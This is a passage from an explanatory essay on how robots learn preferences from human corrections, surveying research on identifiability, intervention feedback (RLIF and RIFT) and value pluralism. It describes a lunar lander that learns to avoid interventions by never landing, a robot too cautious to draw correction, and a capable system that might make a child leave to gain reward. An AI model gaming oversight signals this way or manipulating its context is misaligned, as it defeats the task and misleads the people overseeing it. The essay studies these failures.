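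This would be impractical with a real table covered in cups, but *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* uses extended reality, where the person moves virtual objects around a virtual robot. This also removes the danger of starting a feature trace at the edge. Moving a laptop allowed one of the paper's models to single it out from a cup beside it. The other models that could process the edits marked too wide an area around the laptop as bad.

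The researchers also tried to teach the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. This took twice as many traces, half of them showing that the closed cup didn't matter. Two of the models learned to treat the closed cup as almost harmless. But the designers had labelled the objects by hand as open, fragile or hot, and a model without those labels learned the same rule for both cups. The researchers plan to use edits that stop exactly where the person starts to find the motion acceptable, which could help show how much a preference matters to the person.

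A remark takes much less effort than an edit. If the person says "mind the edge" while pulling the robot inward, the word "edge" rules out the explanation that they want company. QuickLAP, described earlier, can use such a remark only to choose and weight features the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses language to add new features. With either method, the robot still has to connect the word to something it can measure, and people often don't explain themselves when they are trying to stop an accident.

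### What general knowledge adds

A robot could also start with the knowledge that falls break things. Vision-language models have learned a lot about everyday accidents from text and images, so designers may not need to anticipate every hazard. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models recognise physical danger, using scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals and on the physical limits of robots.

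In 319 written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging what an action would do, and the best score was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

The researchers also asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A tabletop robot moving at 30 centimetres per second travels more than 22 centimetres in that time, so it might already have fallen off the table.

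The models also didn't always follow rules they knew. In one test, they read a limit, such as the heaviest weight the robot could lift, then had to point to suitable objects in a picture. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. All of these scores come from models available in September 2025, and the newer models that have since replaced them may do considerably better. Jindal and colleagues also improved performance by training models to reason about the robot's limits before answering.

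Even a model with perfect scores would mainly improve the robot's starting beliefs. In the ten-push example, the penalty could be 0, 20, 100 or 1,000, and a robot that begins with equal belief in each needs four pushes in a row to be 95% sure that the penalty is at least 100. If general knowledge led it to start with 2% on 0, 8% on 20, and 45% each on 100 and 1,000, it would need only one push. It would also keep away from the edge before the first push, which is probably the greater benefit.

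But general knowledge doesn't include this person's wishes. They may be protecting a newspaper, which wouldn't appear in injury reports, or they may want the robot to sweep crumbs over the edge into a bin. The robot still needs corrections to learn these wishes, and it has to let them override its general knowledge. A robot that already keeps well clear of the edge will also be pushed less often there, so it will learn less about how close this person would have let it go.

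## What perfect corrections still leave open

Suppose the person at the table never looks away, reacts instantly, knows the exact chance of a fall and never pushes by mistake. Suppose also that the robot accounts for every feature that matters. Several explanations can still fit every push, and they can imply quite different behaviour once the robot leaves that table.

### Three rules behind the same pushes

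The table is square and 1 metre across. The person pushes the robot inward whenever it comes within 10 centimetres of an edge, and at no other time. They may want to prevent falls, and at this robot's speed the risk justifies a push only within 10 centimetres. They may instead want to keep the outer 10 centimetres clear, whatever the risk of a fall, because the varnish there is still soft. Or they may want the robot to stay within 40 centimetres of the centre in either direction so that everyone can see it.

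On this table, all three rules forbid the same strip. Each fits the pushes and the quiet passes equally well, so a thousand more passes would leave the robot's beliefs about the three rules exactly as they were. Other situations would separate them:

| Would the person push? | Avoid falls | Stay off the outer 10 cm | Stay near the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same table, 5 cm from the edge | yes | yes | yes |
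| Same table with a raised rim, 5 cm from the edge | no | yes | yes |
| Table 2 m across, 30 cm from the edge | no | no | yes |
| Floor of a large room, 5 cm from the wall | no | yes | yes |
| Same table, robot twice as fast, 15 cm from the edge | yes | no | no |

If the person corrects the robot perfectly, one pass along the rim and one on the larger table are enough. The robot can't fall during the rim pass, so that pass is safe but can't show how bad a fall would be.

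Some mix-ups matter more than others. A robot that wrongly learns to stay near the middle will clean only one small square of the living-room floor, but one that wrongly learns a fixed 10-centimetre limit may drive off the table once somebody fits faster motors.

### Moving a penalty without changing the behaviour

Suppose each step in the outer strip carries a 5% chance of a fall. A penalty of 1,000 points for a fall then averages 50 points per step. A penalty of 50 points for every step in the strip, fall or no fall, has the same average. So does a penalty of about 52.6 points for every step that doesn't end in a fall, with no penalty for falls. A person who weighs averages will push equally often in all three cases. If a rim then makes falls impossible, the penalty for a step in the strip is 0 under the first scoring, 50 under the second and about 52.6 under the third.

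Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They catalogue the changes to a reward function that make no difference to a given kind of data, however much of it there is. One such change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same, as in the example. They prove that if a new environment alters the chances of those outcomes, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value in the new environment.

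Even a drop in the chance of a fall from 5% to 4% is enough to make a step in the strip worth +50 points, but the robot would have to believe that a fall loses 9,550 points and that each safe step earns 450. That reward function is implausible. Soft varnish is a more plausible explanation, and the data don't rule it out any better.

The proof requires rewards that can depend on how an action turns out, but a similar ambiguity remains if they depend only on the situation and the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar for a noisily rational person in one known environment. In that setting, behaviour leaves essentially only a "potential" undetermined. This is a number attached to each situation that the reward function can deduct in advance instead of on arrival. The 1,000-point penalty for ending up on the floor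 becomes a 50-point penalty for each step with a 5% chance of ending up there. If somebody then fits a rim that makes the fall impossible, the 50-point penalty remains.

Data from more than one environment can remove much of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, if a person's choices have a certain kind of randomness, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover their reward function up to a constant. So is their behaviour under two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts. In both cases, the reward function has to stay the same throughout.

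A robot that will only ever work at one table doesn't need to resolve the remaining ambiguity. As Skalse and colleagues point out, ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same behaviour.

If the robot could choose its own tests, it could learn quickly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose general concerns, including safety, stay the same from task to task, while each task adds a known reward. The robot varies the known reward and observes what the person does. At the table, it could place a cup of agreed value on a spot in the outer strip. Suppose the person's penalty for driving there is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 points. If they would drive there for a cup worth 500, the penalty is below 500, and the next cup should be worth 250. Ten cups chosen this way narrow the range to about 1 point, whereas pushes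 at a single risk give only a lower bound.

The test is difficult because it has to offer a benefit as large as the harm. This is easy to arrange when the harm is scratched varnish, but it would be grotesque when the harm is an injured child. A person who treats the strip as a hard limit would also turn down every cup.

### The lander that never lands

A robot can also learn to behave so that the person doesn't correct it, without inferring why they would. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

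Like EIL, RLIF is meant to teach a robot to stay out of trouble instead of just copying the escape, such as a safety driver's last-second braking. On average, it did two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger in tests. It assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is bad.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine what happens when interventions provide less information than that. They describe each behaviour by how often the robot takes each action in each situation. All possible behaviours form a many-sided solid. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the behaviours with the lowest rate make up a flat face, edge or corner of the solid. These include only the best behaviour if the person objects to every action except the best one, but may include nearly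 everything the robot could do if the person objects to just one bad action in one place.

The face also leaves out any action that makes a later intervention unavoidable, such as driving at the table edge too fast to stop.

If ten cups are all well inside the table and the person pushes the robot only near the edge, a robot that clears all ten is never pushed, but nor is one that circles the middle and clears none. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the widest gap in true reward between any two behaviours that avoid them. Here the gap is ten cups. A smaller gap means more informative interventions, and when the gap is zero, all behaviours that avoid them do the job equally well.

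In the main example, a supervisor intervenes if a simulated lunar lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid intervention by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

The reason is that RLIF gives every behaviour that avoids intervention the same reward, 0. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a small bonus for varied actions, and only this bonus distinguishes those behaviours. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight on the bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF amounts to choosing among them with a reward of zero everywhere, which does not favour landing.

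Their own method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), uses a prior policy to choose. This is a way of acting that the robot already has, often from copying demonstrations. At each step, the robot's score is

−φ(s, a) − ω D(π ‖ π₀)

where φ is the chance of an intervention, π is the robot's current policy, π₀ is the prior policy, D measures how far the two differ in that situation, and ω is a small positive number. Among the behaviours that avoid intervention, RIFT therefore favours the one closest to what the robot did before.

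Suppose the tabletop robot's prior policy takes the edge route 70% of the time, takes the inner route 25% and stays put 5%. The person's interventions rule out the edge route. With a reward of zero and a bonus for variety, the robot splits its choices evenly between the inner route and staying put. RIFT keeps the prior policy's 25-to-5 ratio, so the robot takes the inner route 83% of the time.

Pronovost and colleagues also tested the lander with late, missing and needless interventions. The figures are the shares of successful landings:

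| | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on time | 62% | 99% |
| Interventions 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for intervention | 20% | 95% |
| Supervisor intervenes needlessly in 99% of otherwise good flights | 59% | 61% |

RIFT has little to learn from in the last row because each needless intervention ends the flight, so few flights reach the landing. In other tests, the supervisor intervened based only on a simple rule about the lander's horizontal movement. Some RIFT landers then crashed into the ground, which the rule did not cover.

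RIFT's improvement comes from the task information in the prior policy. To check this, the researchers trained a prior policy only on interventions. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT hardly improved on it.

The supervisors in these experiments were all programs, because the researchers wanted precise control over how informative the interventions were. By default, the programs knew the best action and intervened when the lander's choice fell short of it by more than a set amount. The experiments are good evidence for the theory, but they can't show how often human supervisors leave such a large gap.

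RIFT also wouldn't determine which of the three rules the person at the table has in mind. If the demonstrator always drove through the middle, the prior policy favours the middle, and the robot will probably keep driving there after somebody fits a rim.

### A wish or a mistake

This ambiguity has been recognised since the field began. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every action, including pushing the robot, is then equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a zero reward.

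Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. For pushes at the table, that margin grows with the penalty for a fall, so the rule would give the largest penalty the designers allow. This is cautious, but the size of the penalty comes from the designers rather than the person.

Stronger assumptions about how people choose can narrow the possible preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning the task. If the robot assumes only that the person will do about as well as possible in the long run, it can work out their preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can also estimate the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation.

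Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more basic problem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A robot sees only the behaviour p(R), and at least four pairs fit the person at the table:

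- They want to prevent falls and are good at it.
- They want the robot to fall and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve this.
- They value each push for its own sake and want nothing further from it.
- They want nothing at all and push by reflex.

Corrections on new tables don't help, because different pairs of planner and reward function can reproduce everything the person would do on any table. With no assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever the robot then does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

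When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for the second person is the first person's program with two minus signs added. The reflex account needs little more than a list of what the person does. The sensible account must also include which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, so it is probably longer, although the researchers argue for this without proving it. They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply.

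Nobody designing a tabletop robot would suspect that the person secretly wants it to fall. But assuming that the person's corrections are flawless is itself a strong normative assumption, and without that assumption, more ordinary corrections become ambiguous. Suppose the person also pushes the robot away from the edge of the rimmed table. A flawless person can't be worried about falls there, so they must want the strip kept clear or the robot near the middle. A real person may have forgotten the rim or be pushing out of habit. The robot may ruin the varnish if it treats the push as a mistake, or leave cups along the rim for good if it treats the push as a wish.

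Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable. One is that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what they want. The robot must also assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, or it must already know what they want in some of the tasks.

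The tape test described earlier is a task of this kind. Someone who pushes the robot away from the tape as asked isn't acting against their own wishes, at least about the tape.

Shah and colleagues tried both versions on simulated people with known biases, using a neural network to learn how each person planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network approximated exact planning poorly, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. They recommended an approach between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

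In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habitual pushing fits this assumption well because it saves working out the risk on every pass, while wanting a fall and always preventing it doesn't fit. They suggest, but don't prove, that this assumption may avoid the problem simplicity couldn't solve.

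Asking the person would help too, and the answer "I forgot about the rim" would settle the ordinary case. But an answer is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that the person is sincere and knows their own reasons. People routinely assume this about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and they think people often agree in their judgments of each other because they share normative assumptions.

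### Too cautious to draw a correction

A robot can learn the right rule and still apply it too strictly. Suppose the person would accept the robot anywhere more than 10 centimetres from the edge, but it has learned to stay 25 centimetres away. It now uses a square of 50 by 50 centimetres, which is only 39% of the permitted 80 by 80. If the person steps in only to prevent danger, they will never correct it again. The robot can't discover its mistake, because the person would be equally likely to leave it alone whether the true limit was 10 centimetres or 25.

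Learning from demonstrations has a similar problem. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* says that learned limits are typically too conservative and forbid everything the expert didn't do, so its method uses demonstrations of several tasks. The method of Chou and colleagues can err in the other direction. It guarantees that the region it marks as unsafe is no larger than the real one, so the robot must still decide how to treat the unmarked area.

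A flawless person might also correct excessive caution. If the robot ignores a cup worth 5 points and a push costs 1 point of effort, they should push it outward. Amin and colleagues rely on this kind of two-sided supervision when the robot can't choose its tasks. Whenever the robot's plan falls short of the best one by more than a set amount ε, for whatever reason, the person shows it the best behaviour. With d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, this happens at most

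2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

times. For three weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 101 demonstrations. If the person objects only to danger, the guarantee no longer covers the robot's overcautious plans.

Small losses can go uncorrected even when correction is two-sided. Suppose an unnecessary detour loses 0.4 points per trip and preventing it takes 1 point of effort. Someone who considers each trip separately won't intervene, so after a thousand trips the robot has lost 400 points. The same applies to danger. If a fall loses 1,000 points and a slightly bolder route adds a 0.0008 chance of one, the expected loss is 0.8 points per trip, which is still too small for the person to correct. Over a thousand trips, that comes to 0.8 extra falls on average. Driving 2 centimetres further in might have lost the robot almost no points, but the person never pushed it that way.

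To find out whether it is too cautious, the robot has to go a little closer to the edge, which is safe only if the person corrects it flawlessly. Fitting a rim to the edge would remove the danger, but then anyone who only wants to prevent falls would have no reason to push the robot. A virtual drop or a direct question would be a better test.

### A penalty, or a reason for one

Suppose the robot eventually learns, correctly, that the person minds falls and that on this table they treat a fall as exactly as bad as 1,000 pushes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against calling this number one of the person's values and using it everywhere. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference captures only that one option is better than another, not why.

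The person at the table could have arrived at 1,000 for several reasons. They may believe the robot is fragile, and will stop pushing once they learn it can survive a drop. They may be supervising the robot at work, where the manual forbids falls, and not mind if their own robot falls off the sofa at home. They may be following a household rule to keep things away from edges because of the cat, and the rule will end when the cat dies. Or they may be afraid for a child who plays under the table, and only in this case would they care just as much about a flowerpot on a balcony.

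These people all give the same corrections today. The robot could tell them apart by seeing whether their corrections change after the belief, the role or the rule changes, or when the child leaves the room. More passes under the same conditions wouldn't help, for the same reason as with the three rules.

One response is to make the reward function depend on the context, with a separate penalty when the child is present. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for a robot with a limited job. They warn that a more capable system, which adds up its reward across contexts, has an incentive to bring about the contexts that give the most reward. For example, a robot that collects more cups when the child is away would get more reward by making the child leave.

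There may also be no exact penalty to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes can't rank two options, yet don't consider them equal, because the options matter in such different ways. A parent may have no rate at which clean tables make up for a risk to a child. In that case, neither 1,000 nor 10,000 would be the correct penalty, no matter how many flawless pushes the robot observed.

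They would instead have an assistant follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected agree on. For the tabletop robot, one standard might be that it doesn't drop things on anybody, whoever is supervising it. Their paper is a broad philosophical review and, by its own account, doesn't try to settle any one point. It also allows for learned penalties in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing against another, and clearing cups from one table is a very narrow task. The case for asking about reasons is stronger when the same robot also works on the balcony.
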